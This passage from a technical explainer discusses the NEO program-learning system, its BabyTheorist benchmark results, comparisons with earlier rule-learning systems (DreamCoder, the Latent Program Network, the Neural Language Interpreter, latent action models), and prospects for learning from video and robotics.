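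The generator also makes some sequences recur. For each program length from two to ten steps, it keeps a pool of sequences to reuse, initially at most twenty. Half the time it uses a complete sequence from the pool, and otherwise it chains shorter ones. A learner that already has the primitives can therefore benefit from also storing common sequences as units, whereas in GridWorld these composites were a fault when they replaced the primitives.

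A filter rejects programs whose steps cancel out or have a shorter equivalent, to keep out, for example, six-step programs whose result could be reached in two. Baek and colleagues checked 4,000 accepted tasks of up to four steps with an independent search and found a shorter explanation for only 18.

### Eight levels and a pass mark

The benchmark has eight levels, and higher levels have longer programs. At Level 1, about 30% of programs have one step, 50% have two, 15% have three or four, and the rest have five to ten. At Level 8, the most common length is nine steps and the longest is seventeen.

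At each level, a learner first takes an entry test. If it solves at least 80% of the tasks, it skips training and moves to the next level. Otherwise, it trains on 250,000 ungrouped observation pairs and takes the test again. If it still scores below 80%, the run ends. The final score is the sum of the percentages from every level attempted, so a perfect learner would get 800 points.

Each test has 10,000 tasks. A task has two to five support pairs from the same hidden program and one query scene. The predicted query result counts as correct only if all 225 cells are right. NEO infers a program from each support pair, tries every candidate on all the support scenes, and keeps the one that fits the most of them.

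Unlike OTIB, BabyTheorist doesn't appear to hold back particular combinations from training. Eight primitives allow at most 64 two-step programs, and about 125,000 of the Level 1 training pairs come from two-step programs, so a learner will have practised nearly all of them. The entry tests are the main check on unfamiliar programs, because the learner takes them before training on the new level's longer programs.

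### No trained model passed Level 2

These are the average scores. Each trained model had three runs, and the two language models at the bottom answered 100 tasks per mode without training on the benchmark.

| Model | Single-A | Single-B | Multi-A | Multi-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 136.8 | 137.7 | 36.7 | 22.6 |
| One symbol | 52.5 | 54.5 | 16.1 | 8.5 |
| Continuous vector | 15.9 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
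| Refined vector | 16.8 | 17.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| One vector per object | – | – | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Autoregressive Transformer | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59 | 52 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

NEO was the only model to reach Level 2, and only with a single object. With two or three objects it fell far short of Level 1, though it still scored more than twice as high as the next-best trained model.

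NEO's two single-object averages have a standard deviation of nearly 50 points, largely because of how runs are scored. A run needs 80% at Level 1 to go on to Level 2 and earn more points, so one that gets 79% ends with 79 points. The settings list three runs at Level 1, with random seeds 40, 41 and 42, but only 40 and 42 at Level 2, so one run probably failed Level 1.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of NEO's Level 2 scores. In a separate analysis of saved outputs, Baek and colleagues report that NEO solved 85.8% of the single-object tasks at Level 1, averaged over three runs. If those are the same three runs, their Level 1 scores add up to about 257 points, out of a total of 410 in Single-A and 413 in Single-B. The remaining points average 76% to 78% per run for the two runs that reached Level 2.

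The spread suggests that the third run came very close to passing. Two runs with about 165 points and one with just under 80 would produce almost exactly the reported figures, if these are sample standard deviations. The paper labels them as population standard deviations, but for models that stopped at Level 1 they are about 1.2 times the spreads it reports elsewhere. With three runs, a sample standard deviation is about 1.2 times the population one. If so, NEO missed the mark by a fraction of a point in one run and by two to four points in the others. Its single-object results were therefore better than "only Level 2 of eight" suggests, though that description is true.

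### Longer programs with one object

NEO's accuracy at Level 1 fell from 96.5% on one-step programs to 88.2% on two-step programs. The paper gives no separate figure for programs with three or more steps, but the overall accuracy of 85.8% implies that NEO solved about 64% of them. Of the 10,000 tasks, 2,944 had one step, 5,017 had two and 2,039 had more.

The same subtraction implies that the one-symbol model solved only 6% or 7% of these longer programs, compared with 61.6% of the two-step ones. Its 40 symbols in these modes are enough for many of the short changes but far too few for the hundreds of three-step sequences. This is good evidence that composing steps still helps when movement, rotation and colour changes occur together.

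On two-step tasks, NEO's output also rarely matched just one of the two operations. This happened in 0.55% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the one-symbol model and about 15% for the continuous vector. In a few tasks where joint inference had failed, Baek and colleagues supplied the true scene between the two steps and let the model infer each step separately, and it then got the query right. Those models could evidently represent both steps but couldn't infer them from the combined change.

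Even so, 64% on the longer programs was too low for Level 2, where they make up about 61% of the tasks instead of 20%. Many of the failures may come from steps that don't combine properly, as in the earlier cases where NEO turned an object correctly and then moved it too short a distance. Programs of the form "rotate, then move" are the ones where order matters, so an unreliable step after a rotation lowers the score here, though it is unclear how many of NEO's errors this explains.

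NEO's step limit would have become a problem soon afterwards. The researchers let it use at most four symbols in the single-object modes. At Level 3, a fifth of the programs have more than four steps, so to stay safely above the pass mark, NEO would need either a higher limit or single symbols that stand for common sequences of steps.

The Single-B result is more encouraging. Level 2 of Single-B adds the operation that hollows out a shape, which the generator uses in about half of the multi-step programs. If the two runs averaged 78% at that level, as the reconstruction suggests, they must have solved many tasks that involved hollowing. So NEO can apparently learn a new operation after it has learned the first eight.

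### The right change on the wrong object

With two objects, a typical error is to apply the correct operation to the wrong object. Baek and colleagues found that NEO did this in 25.4% of the 2,177 one-step tasks in Multi-A in which only one object should change.

In one example, both support pairs show a change to an object that is both the rightmost and the first in reading order. In the query, these are two different objects. NEO changes the rightmost one, but the hidden program selects the first. Multi-A never selects objects by left and right, so Baek and colleagues conclude that a learner needs to pick up the environment's conventions for selection.

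The training pairs may not contain that information, though. A single pair shows which object changed but not why. With two objects, a learner can describe every pair equally well using "the first" and "the second" or "the left one" and "the right one". If the generator picks both objects equally often (the paper doesn't say), no number of ungrouped pairs can distinguish the two conventions. Only the support pairs in a test task could do so. The benchmark adds support pairs when the existing ones leave the answer open, but it checks only against its own selection rules, which don't include "rightmost" in Multi-A. Some of these errors may therefore come from missing evidence.

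Wrong-object errors also account for only a small part of NEO's failures. The 25.4% amounts to 5.5% of all Multi-A tasks at Level 1, while NEO failed 63% of those tasks. The true share could be much larger, because the count leaves out longer programs, where NEO may make the same mistake without producing a recognisable result. In Multi-B the rate was 15.2% of the comparable tasks, but this doesn't mean that NEO chose objects better there, because an error counts only if the change itself comes out perfectly.

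NEO has no separate component for choosing an object, so each symbol has to stand for a whole step, such as "move the first object left". Moving the second object left needs another symbol, and what NEO learns about moving one object doesn't automatically carry over to the others. It separated "left" from "down" in GridWorld, but its design gives it no direct way to separate "left" from "the first object". Baek and colleagues gave it 40 symbols in Multi-A, where a step has 22 possibilities, and 160 in Multi-B, where by their count a step has 162 at Level 1.

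Giving each object its own vector wasn't enough either. That model scored higher than the plain continuous vector in Multi-B but lower in Multi-A. It can change each object independently, but it still has to match each change from the supports to the right object in the query.

NEO's lead in these modes seems to come from reproducing the supports more often. In Multi-A, it reproduced all the supports in 39.1% of tasks, against 10.9% for the one-symbol model. When the supports did fit, both models solved the query about half the time (52.7% for NEO and 51.8% for the one-symbol model). These two percentages cover different sets of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that NEO can describe more changes than the one-symbol model and is no better at choosing which object a change applies to. With a single object, NEO solved 92.1% of the queries whose supports it had fitted.

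### Fitting every example and missing the rule

The autoregressive Transformer had the largest gap between explaining the support pairs and transferring to the queries. This is the standard architecture of language models, here trained from scratch to generate the second grid cell by cell from the first. It reproduced every support pair in 99.95% of the single-object tasks at Level 1 but solved only 7.3% of the queries.

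Its training explains much of this. The first scene doesn't determine what will happen next, so a network that sees only x can at best learn which results are common. All the information about a particular task has to come from the support pairs. Baek and colleagues therefore trained a small set of extra weights on those pairs, for 400 steps per task, before the network predicted the query result. With only two to five pairs per task, the network could memorise them in that many steps. It solved only 13.1% of the queries even on one-step programs.

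The near-perfect fit is weak evidence about Transformers in general, since NEO's own encoder and executor also use Transformer layers. It shows how misleading the support score can be when a model trains on the supports. The refined vector had a milder form of the same problem. On one-step tasks, refinement corrected 3.8% of the answers and spoiled 3.4% that had been right, even though it fit the supports more closely.

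### A learner that starts with the true operations

Baek and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of learning the operations from that of finding the right sequence, so they built a learner that only has to find the sequence. It receives the true primitives and selectors, along with code that executes them perfectly. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bringing the grid closer to the target and for matching it exactly. In the test, the trained network guides a search for one program that reproduces all the supports.

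| Mode | Score | Levels passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-A | 680.2 | All 8 |
| Single-B | 500.4 | 5 |
| Multi-A | 331.8 | 3 |
| Multi-B | 52.5 | None |

Baek and colleagues infer that learning the operations is a major source of difficulty when there is one object, and that choosing and combining them remains hard in richer scenes, even for a learner that already knows them. The second inference is well supported, because that learner failed Level 1 of Multi-B in all three runs.

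The first half needs qualification because the learner also has a better search than NEO. It checks partial programs against all the support pairs at once, whereas NEO commits to one program for each pair. Before any training, this search already solved 84.8% to 85.5% of the single-object tasks at Level 1. It could do this because it keeps eight partial programs at a time and tries up to 16 continuations of each. With eight primitives, it can therefore try all 64 two-step programs, and programs of one or two steps make up 80% of Level 1.

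NEO's 85.8% at Level 1 is thus about what an untrained search achieves with perfect operations. NEO had to learn its operations from unlabelled pairs, but for short programs this left it at little disadvantage. What held it back at Level 2 is less clear. Its symbols may have been too unreliable over three or more steps, or it may have chosen badly among good ones. The BabyTheorist runs don't appear to include NEO-S, the variant that samples many candidate programs. Testing it would help distinguish between these explanations.

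In Multi-B, the limited search budget hurts the informed learner. Level 1 has about 162 possible steps. The 16 continuations cover roughly a tenth of them, and the network has to rank the right one among those 16. A larger search might do better, and Baek and colleagues caution that their scores are not an upper bound. They also chose some of the settings using the public test tasks, which may inflate the results slightly.

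### GPT-5.6 Sol without training on the stream

Baek and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. It received each task as lists of numbers, with two to five examples and a query, and answered without tools such as a code interpreter. It had no access to the 250,000 training pairs. The researchers ran 100 tasks for every level and mode, whether or not the model had passed the level before. These are some of the percentages it solved:

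| Mode | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-A | 58 | 68 | 55 | 44 | 31 |
| Single-B | 64 | 69 | 57 | 39 | 40 |
| Multi-A | 51 | 48 | 50 | 42 | 30 |
| Multi-B | 52 | 48 | 53 | 29 | 33 |

By the benchmark's rules, it would have stopped at Level 1 in every mode. It trailed NEO by more than 20 points with one object but beat NEO with several, by about 14 points in Multi-A and 29 in Multi-B. In Multi-B, it did about as well as the learner that knew all the operations. With 100 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so small differences between cells mean little.

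At Level 8, about 19 in 20 programs have five or more steps. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about a third of the Level 8 tasks from a few examples, while no trained baseline qualified for Level 3. These results aren't directly comparable, because the language model can use whatever it learned about grids, shapes and puzzles in its own training. Its results also aren't evidence about learning from ungrouped pairs, which is what BabyTheorist is meant to measure.

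Of the model's 400 answers at Level 1, 175 were wrong, including 21 that weren't valid grids. In 89 of the other 154, the objects had the right shapes and colours but were in the wrong places. For example, an object two cells high should have moved up two cells, but the model moved it up three. One would expect this sort of mistake from a solver that hasn't learned how objects usually move in these tasks. If the objects in the supports were all three cells high, "move up three" would fit them as well as "move up by your own height". NEO has seen thousands of objects of different sizes move, so it has far more evidence for the second rule.

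Baek and colleagues can't tell from the outputs whether the model inferred a wrong rule or misapplied a right one. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance because it gives the model explicit rules. It presented GPT-5.6 Sol with a grid of about 250 cells and a list of events, and asked for the final grid, also without tools. The model's answer was exactly right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. Over lists of 8, 16, 32 and 64 events combined, it was right 41% of the time.

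On one-step BabyTheorist tasks at Level 1, the model was right only 68% of the time. The operations differ between the two benchmarks, but mistakes in carrying out the rules probably explain only a small part of those errors, and wrong rules explain the rest. Execution must cause considerably more errors on long programs, because Xu and colleagues found that the model's errors grew with the number of events even when it had nothing to infer.

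Stronger models have since appeared. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a set of 255 human-written puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60.0%. A closer parallel is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its private reasoning between moves. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation it invented. Unlike BabyTheorist, these games let the player try something and watch the result.

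The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is also a reason not to read too much into a score from one test set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play in the same games to software that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. BabyTheorist needs only one answer per task, so that fault can't have affected it. The ban on tools may have mattered more, because a model that can write and run code could test each candidate rule on the supports and compute the query grid exactly. That would remove the execution errors and many of the wrong distances. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a BabyTheorist result for a newer model, or for any language model with a code interpreter.

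## How does NEO differ from earlier programs that learn rules or actions?

NEO learns its own elementary operations instead of relying on people to supply them, trains on before-and-after pairs that aren't grouped by shared rule, and can chain several learned operations to explain one change. Earlier systems had these features separately, but none of those described here had all three. The Neural Language Interpreter, which appeared shortly before NEO, came close.

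### Systems that write rules in symbols

DreamCoder, a system by Ellis and colleagues, starts with a small, human-written programming language and alternates between a "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, it searches for a program that solves each training task, using a neural network to predict which functions will help. In one sleep phase, it finds pieces of code that recur in its solutions and uses description length to decide which to add to its library. In the other, it trains the network on solved tasks and on problems it generates by running random programs. Later solutions can use the new functions, so the library grows in layers. For example, DreamCoder built a function for sorting lists from simpler functions it had found earlier.

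DreamCoder works from small operations towards large ones. NEO has to work in the opposite direction because its training pairs show composite changes, which it must break into parts. DreamCoder also gets several input-output examples for each task, with the guarantee that one program produced them all.

Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind described the Apperception Engine in 2019. It takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a logical theory that would generate them. A theory lists the objects that exist, their initial state, and rules for how one moment leads to the next. For a row of cells that switch on and off, one rule might be "if a cell is off and its right-hand neighbour is on, the cell will be on at the next step". The search favours small theories, which can include objects that no sensor detects, so the engine can handle scenes where one object hides another. On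 sequence puzzles from intelligence tests, it did about as well as people. But the original version needed readings in symbolic form, and it built a new theory for every sequence without keeping operations to reuse on the next.

The AI Physicist, which Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark of MIT presented in 2018, is closer to NEO in its training data. It learned from the motion of a ball through simulated worlds where different regions had different laws, such as gravity in one and a magnetic field in another. The data didn't label the regions or identify which observations shared a law. The system trained several small prediction functions at once, with a loss that depended mostly on whichever function predicted each observation best, so each function specialised in one law. A classifier learned where each function applied. The system then simplified the functions into formulas, merged similar ones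 and stored them for reuse in later worlds. Wu and Tegmark reported prediction errors about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary network of similar complexity.

Learning from ungrouped observations and having functions compete to explain them both predate NEO. But the AI Physicist applied one law at each moment, so it didn't have to split an observed change into a sequence of hidden operations, which is NEO's main task. It could, however, predict the next observation from the present one, because its classifier chose the law without using the result.

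### What grouped examples give away

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) introduced the Latent Program Network (LPN), which represents a whole program as one vector instead of writing it in a given programming language. An encoder turns each example of a task into a vector, the network averages these vectors, and a decoder uses the average to turn a new input into an output. During a test, LPN can also search for a better vector by adjusting the average step by step so that the decoder reproduces the example outputs more accurately. On unfamiliar puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule, more of this search raised the share solved from 7.75% to 15.5%.

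LPN needs training examples in groups, with one hidden program behind each group. To reconstruct the output yᵢ of one example, the network may read all the others in the group but not example i itself. Before any refinement, it uses the vector

z̄ᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} z_j,

where n is the number of examples and z_j is the vector inferred from example j. If the encoder could read yᵢ, Macfarlane and Bonnet explain, it could simply compress that answer and learn nothing about the program.

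A vector that stores an object's end position gives the wrong result for another object that makes the same move from a different cell. Training on grouped examples penalises this mistake immediately, but training on ungrouped pairs does not, because the vector still reconstructs its own pair without error. LPN therefore trains on something close to the transferability test, which NEO's researchers apply only after training.

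In their appendix, Baek and colleagues describe grouping examples by rule as a form of supervision, because it indicates which part of the variation between examples is due to the program. Grouping also makes data harder to collect, since someone has to write the programs or at least sort the observations by the rule behind them, and two frames from a video don't come with that information.

The refined-vector baseline compared with NEO imitates LPN's search, but it was trained on single pairs and so lacked the grouped training that LPN relies on as a safeguard. Its failure to transfer any new combination in GridWorld shows how a single vector can fail without that safeguard, but it is weak evidence about LPN as Macfarlane and Bonnet designed it.

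NEO does not need such groups to avoid storing answers. Baek and colleagues attribute the separation of rule from example to the length rule and state grounding, but their results suggest that the small codebook is responsible for much of it. In GridWorld, the one-symbol model had neither a length rule nor a grounding penalty, yet it transferred nearly all the trained moves, probably because it had too few symbols to store every end position. A learner can evidently separate a move from its end position without grounding, although grounding matters for learning steps that NEO can chain.

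Grouping also leaves a large part of the problem unsolved, because a learner can use it to find that two examples share "up, right", but not that "up" and "right" are separate operations. Learning that they are separate requires a way to build programs from parts.

### Symbols learned from grouped examples

The Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) adds such parts to LPN's approach. It replaces LPN's single vector with a sequence of symbols from a learned codebook (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*). As in NEO, the symbols start without meaning, and one shared network learns what each does.

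NLI's encoder reads all but one of the examples in a group and outputs the whole sequence of symbols. An interpreter applies them one at a time to the left-out example's input, and training compares the result with the true output. A special "skip" symbol does nothing, so a program can be shorter than the maximum length. Where NEO snaps to the nearest symbol, NLI blends all the symbols in proportion to their probabilities, with some random noise, and gradually lowers a temperature until nearly all the weight falls on one. Because the blend changes smoothly, gradients can pass through it.

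The same property lets NLI search during the test. It starts from several variants of the encoder's first guess and adjusts each one so that the program fits the examples better. NEO-S instead samples complete programs and discards those that don't fit.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested NLI on sequences of 20 items. In two of the tests, the hidden program shifts a sequence to the left by some number of places. In the third, networks trained on single operations had to combine them. The table gives the share of unfamiliar tasks that each method solved, averaged over three training runs:

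| Training | Test | LPN with search | NLI, first guess | NLI, sampling | NLI, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1–5 | Shifts of 6–10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Shifts of 7–9 | Shifts of 1–3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Single operations | Combinations | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

All of these methods solved every task of the kind they had trained on. LPN failed almost completely on unfamiliar shifts even though it trained on grouped examples, which confirms that grouping alone doesn't make a learner break programs into parts.

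The test on shifts of 1 to 3 is closest to NEO's discovery of moves that never occurred alone. A network could store the training shifts as three separate symbols for 7, 8 and 9, which would be useless in the test. It could also use one symbol for a shift of 7 and another for a shift of 1, and write 9 as "7, 1, 1". Those two symbols are enough for every shift in the test.

NLI's training encourages the smaller dictionary by penalising an estimate of how many different symbols the programs in a training batch use. It has no separate penalty for long programs. NEO's length rule does roughly the opposite, since it considers the number of steps and ignores the number of symbols. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed NLI's penalty, performance fell slightly overall. The penalty had helped with extracting small shifts from large ones but made no difference to longer programs. This modestly supports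 the idea that penalising dictionary size favours small operations, though NLI mostly managed without the penalty.

NLI's learned symbols can be read much like NEO's. In the test with longer shifts, symbol 231 moved the sequence one place and symbol 476 moved it two. NLI expressed a shift of 8, which it had never trained on, with four uses of 231 and two of 476, although four uses of 476 would have been shorter. Symbol 476 was redundant because two uses of 231 have the same effect, but it did no harm here because the single-place shift was still available.

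NLI also resembles NEO in how it handles the states between steps. After each symbol, NLI's interpreter turns its state into probabilities over possible sequence items, then builds the next state from them. This keeps intermediate results close to a possible sequence, much as state grounding keeps NEO's close to valid scenes. Without discrete intermediate results, NLI's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%. NEO failed completely without state grounding. The two mechanisms differ, but both results suggest that reusable steps need intermediate states in a form that later steps can use.

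NLI depends on search much more than NEO did in GridWorld, where NEO transferred to most new combinations without search. One likely reason is that NEO chooses each step after observing the result of the last, whereas NLI's encoder proposes the full sequence at once. But the tasks also differ, and NEO's unaided choices failed on long multiplications, so the comparison doesn't establish that choosing step by step is better.

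Neither the NEO paper nor the BabyTheorist paper tests NEO against NLI. In the NEO paper's appendix, Baek and colleagues argue that NLI solves a different problem because it uses grouped examples. A comparison is still possible, though the difference is a fair reason for caution. NLI's training leaves an example out of what the encoder receives, so with single pairs the encoder would have no input. One could train NEO on grouped data and score each program on another example from its group, or remove NLI's exclusion rule and check whether its symbols start storing answers. Either experiment would help show how much NEO's results depend on its architecture.

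NLI has been tested on a wider range of operations. On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short programs that sort, filter and otherwise transform lists of numbers, Macfarlane and colleagues found it competitive with systems that were given the true programs during training. It handled longer programs and new combinations better than LPN, while LPN did better when the order of operations changed. Their training set had 11.6 million tasks. They identify the computation required for search as the main bottleneck and note that NLI's symbols can't take arguments, so it has no single "add k" operation that works for any k. NEO's symbols have the same limitation.

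### One code between two video frames

Latent action models such as LAPO, Genie and AdaWorld also learn unlabelled operations, but they were developed for video. Each infers a code for what changed between two successive frames, in the hope that the code will correspond to an action, like a game character jumping or a robot moving its arm.

The mechanism has two halves. An inverse model sees the present frame o and the next frame o′ and produces a code z. A forward model sees only o and z and has to reconstruct o′:

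z = I(o, o′), ô′ = F(o, z).

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between ô′ and o′. If z could carry unlimited information, the inverse model could put the whole next frame into it. Genie therefore restricts z to codes from a small codebook, and AdaWorld penalises continuous codes that carry too much information.

NEO's theory programmer does the same job as the inverse model in LAPO and Genie, and its executor does the same job as the forward model. The one-symbol baseline, which is in effect NEO limited to a single step, therefore resembles those two programs.

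A latent action model can produce a sequence of codes, but it produces one for each gap between video frames, so the frames determine where each code begins and ends. If an object moves left and down between two frames, a single code has to cover both movements. If a slow movement takes ten frames, the model describes it with ten codes. The model is trained with the intermediate frames, so it doesn't have to reconstruct missing steps between two distant ones. NEO does have to work out those steps, because it is given only the before and after observations.

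After training a latent action model, one could search for a sequence of its codes that connects two distant scenes. The published comparison with NEO didn't do this. It also trained the baselines on complete changes instead of successive frames, so they failed at a task they weren't designed for.

*Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI* (2026) combines actions by adding their codes. Within a scene, its model requires the code for the change from frame 1 to frame 3 to equal the code for 1 to 2 plus the code for 2 to 3. This suits displacements, because moving two centimetres and then three is the same as moving five. But addition gives the same sum in either order, so it can't by itself distinguish "move, then rotate" from "rotate, then move". NEO's ordered programs can represent that difference.

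A single code also works poorly when several things in a video move at once, because it has to represent every combination of their actions. If each of three cars can do one of four things, there are 4³ = 64 combinations. *Factored Latent Action World Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FLAM, which divides the scene into "slots" that compete to represent different parts of the picture, and infers a separate code for each slot. All slots share the same inverse and forward models, so what FLAM learns about one car's turn can apply to another's. Each slot's prediction also depends on the other slots, because one thing's movement can affect another's, as when a car carries a passenger.

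Wang and colleagues tested FLAM on simulated games and real driving videos, where it predicted frames more accurately than models with one code per scene. The FLAM and NEO papers appeared at the same ICML conference. FLAM divides a change between objects, whereas NEO divides it into successive steps. A learner needs to divide changes in both ways in BabyTheorist's multi-object scenes, where a FLAM-style baseline also failed the first level. For future work, Baek and colleagues propose that learners find reusable ways to select an object and combine them with reusable operations.

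This table compares the systems on the three questions:

| System | Elementary operations | Training examples | Several operations per change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Given, then extended | Grouped by task | Yes |
| Apperception Engine | Rules found in a given logical language | One sequence at a time | Several rules can apply at each moment |
| AI Physicist | Learned | Ungrouped | No, one law at a time |
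| LPN | No separate operations | Grouped by program | No |
| NLI | Learned | Grouped by program | Yes |
| LAPO, Genie, AdaWorld | Learned | Successive video frames | No, one code per gap |
| FLAM | Learned | Successive video frames | One code per slot |
| NEO | Learned | Ungrouped pairs | Yes |

### Moving cameras and changing backgrounds

Video has no labels for operations and no groups, so it seems a natural source of training data for NEO. Baek and colleagues suggest using it, though neither of their papers includes an experiment with video. Latent action models have already been trained on video, and NEO would face the same difficulties they did.

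Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the networks with linear functions so that they could solve the training problem exactly. They wrote the next observation as

o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the change that the agent's action causes and ε is everything else, such as a flickering light or another agent's movement. When neither q nor ε correlates with o, training amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The code keeps the largest components of q + ε, whatever their cause. If ε is zero and the code is large enough, it captures the action completely. If a passing lorry changes many more pixels than a robot's hand, the code will mostly describe the lorry.

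In the same analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that latent actions capture controllable changes less well when the action depends on what is in the scene, so more random behaviour makes better training data. Behaviour in ordinary video is far from random, because a person who reaches for a kettle usually lifts it. NEO's formal set-up avoids this problem by drawing the hidden program independently of the starting scene.

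Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, studied how unrelated changes get into the code. The forward model has to reconstruct the next frame, including any new background. Only the inverse model receives that background as input, so the information can reach the forward model only through the code. In their linear model, if the background varies in enough ways, every solution that minimises the reconstruction error has a code that contains background information.

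They also tested this on LAPA, a latent action model for robots, using real recordings and edited copies that show a different robot making the same movement. They inferred a code from a starting frame with the original robot and a next frame with the substitute, then gave the forward model that code and the same starting frame. If the code described only the movement, the output should have shown the original robot in its new position. It resembled the substitute instead, so the code had also carried over the appearance of the future frame. The output's squared error against the original robot's true next frame was about five times that of a normal reconstruction. Against the substitute's frame, the error was only about one and a half times the model's usual error for that robot.

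A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer to NEO's GridWorld. A square moves in four directions in the top three rows of a four-by-four grid, while the four cells of the bottom row switch on and off at random. The model picks its codes from a codebook, as NEO does. As the researchers made the random cells brighter, the model's codes described more of the noise and became less consistent for the same movement. Four cells have only 16 on-off patterns, so a small codebook can hold them all. Limiting the codebook's size, which discourages storing end positions in NEO's GridWorld, therefore can't be relied on to keep out noise.

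Several remedies worked, but each uses extra information. One is to train the code to predict the true action or the pattern of movement across the image. Another is to show the same movement against two backgrounds, infer the code from one version and reconstruct the other. This is a form of grouping, because the two pairs are known to share an action and training penalises a code that describes only one of them. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) takes a related approach with a large pretrained video model, training on pairs that differ only in their motion.

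Lee and colleagues also recommend an encoder that responds little to the background. With DINOv2, a pretrained image network, their model attended mainly to the parts of the scene that mattered for the robot's task, while a model trained on raw pixels often attended to the background. NEO's encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the entire observation, so their training doesn't teach them to leave out background details such as walls and shadows.

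### Could NEO learn from ordinary video?

NEO has an advantage over models with a single code per change because it can describe simultaneous changes as successive steps, as it does with "left" and "down". If a hand lifts a cup while a lamp comes on, NEO could explain the change as "lift the cup, switch on the lamp". State grounding wouldn't prevent this, because the intermediate scene, with the cup raised and the lamp still off, is valid. If lifting and lighting also occur in other combinations, NEO might learn them as separate operations, and a user could then remove the lamp step from the program and keep the lift.

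That depends on unrelated changes being few, discrete and repeatable, as they are in NEO's experiments. But a camera can turn by any angle, so NEO would need either a separate symbol for each useful angle or a small turn that it repeats many times, and it used at most four steps in training. If it approximated the angle, every edge in the picture would be slightly out of place, which could add up to a larger error than a cup in the wrong position. Training would then favour symbols that describe the camera more precisely over symbols that move the cup.

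Hidden parts of a scene cause a more basic difficulty. NEO assumes that y = f_τ(x), so the starting scene and the program together determine the result. When a camera turns, it reveals things that weren't in x, and the program would have to supply their appearance. But NEO's settings for photographs allow 16 symbols in up to three steps, or 4,368 programs. The choice of program therefore conveys only about 12 bits, while even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. This limit helps keep NEO from storing a complete future frame in the program, but it also makes an accurate reconstruction impossible, and NEO would use the few bits for whatever reduced the error most.

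Even when everything is visible, chance causes the same problem. If a cup falls and breaks, the same operation can produce different fragments each time. NEO's executor always gives one result for a given state and symbol, so it would have to average the possible outcomes or learn several symbols for them.

Latent action models can learn useful codes for actions from messy video. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trained such models on varied footage in which different people and devices perform the actions. Because these actors have no common body, the codes mainly described changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera. They were still good enough for planning once a separate network had learned to translate known actions into them. Such codes are less general than the "left" that NEO learned in GridWorld, which moves an object wherever it stands.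 If NEO learned symbols like "something moves in the top-left corner" from such footage, it would need many more of them, and its programs would transfer to fewer scenes.

### What a robot would need

The main practical reason to learn actions from video is to train robots, since video is plentiful but recordings with exact motor commands are scarce. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists latent action pretraining as one of four lines of research behind current models that combine prediction with control. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the approach is attractive because real actions are specific to a particular body but observations aren't, so learned codes can serve as a layer between the two.

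Wang and colleagues follow the usual procedure. They train a network on a small set of labelled demonstrations to translate codes into real actions. The network then labels a much larger collection of videos, and a robot or game-playing program learns to imitate the labelled behaviour. NEO's symbols could in principle replace these codes.

NEO might have an advantage in planning, because its theory programmer already chooses steps towards a target scene. Given pictures of a table as it is and as it should be, NEO could propose a sequence of changes that leads from one to the other. A latent action model's inverse network also reads the later frame, but it returns only a single code, and another component does the planning.

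A robot might not be able to make the changes NEO proposes. NEO learns from any recurring change and doesn't record who or what caused it, so "the lamp comes on" could be a symbol just like "the cup moves left". A plan could also put the steps in an impossible order. "Left, down" and "down, left" may explain a change equally well, but a wall may block the robot from following one of them. The training pairs show that a change happened, but a robot also has to know which of its movements would cause it and under what conditions. Baek and colleagues state that NEO is meant for explanation, not for learning actions for control, and they have not connected it to a robot.

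## Does NEO build theories?

Baek and colleagues call each program that NEO infers a theory of the change it explains. Their case for using the word has four steps:

1. Understanding the world takes explanations that are explicit, carry over to new cases and have parts that can form new explanations.
2. A network can predict accurately without having such explanations.
3. A program is such an explanation if it transfers to new scenes and its operations work in new combinations.
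4. A network that learns such programs from observation therefore learns theories.

NEO's programs count as theories partly by definition. The NEO paper defines theorizing as the ability to discover reusable primitives, compose them, and explain new cases with new compositions. By that definition, NEO theorized in GridWorld, where it did all three. Whether the definition captures what people mean by a theory is a separate question. Baek and colleagues support their definition with a philosophical view of thinking and a psychological view of children.

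### Thinking in a language

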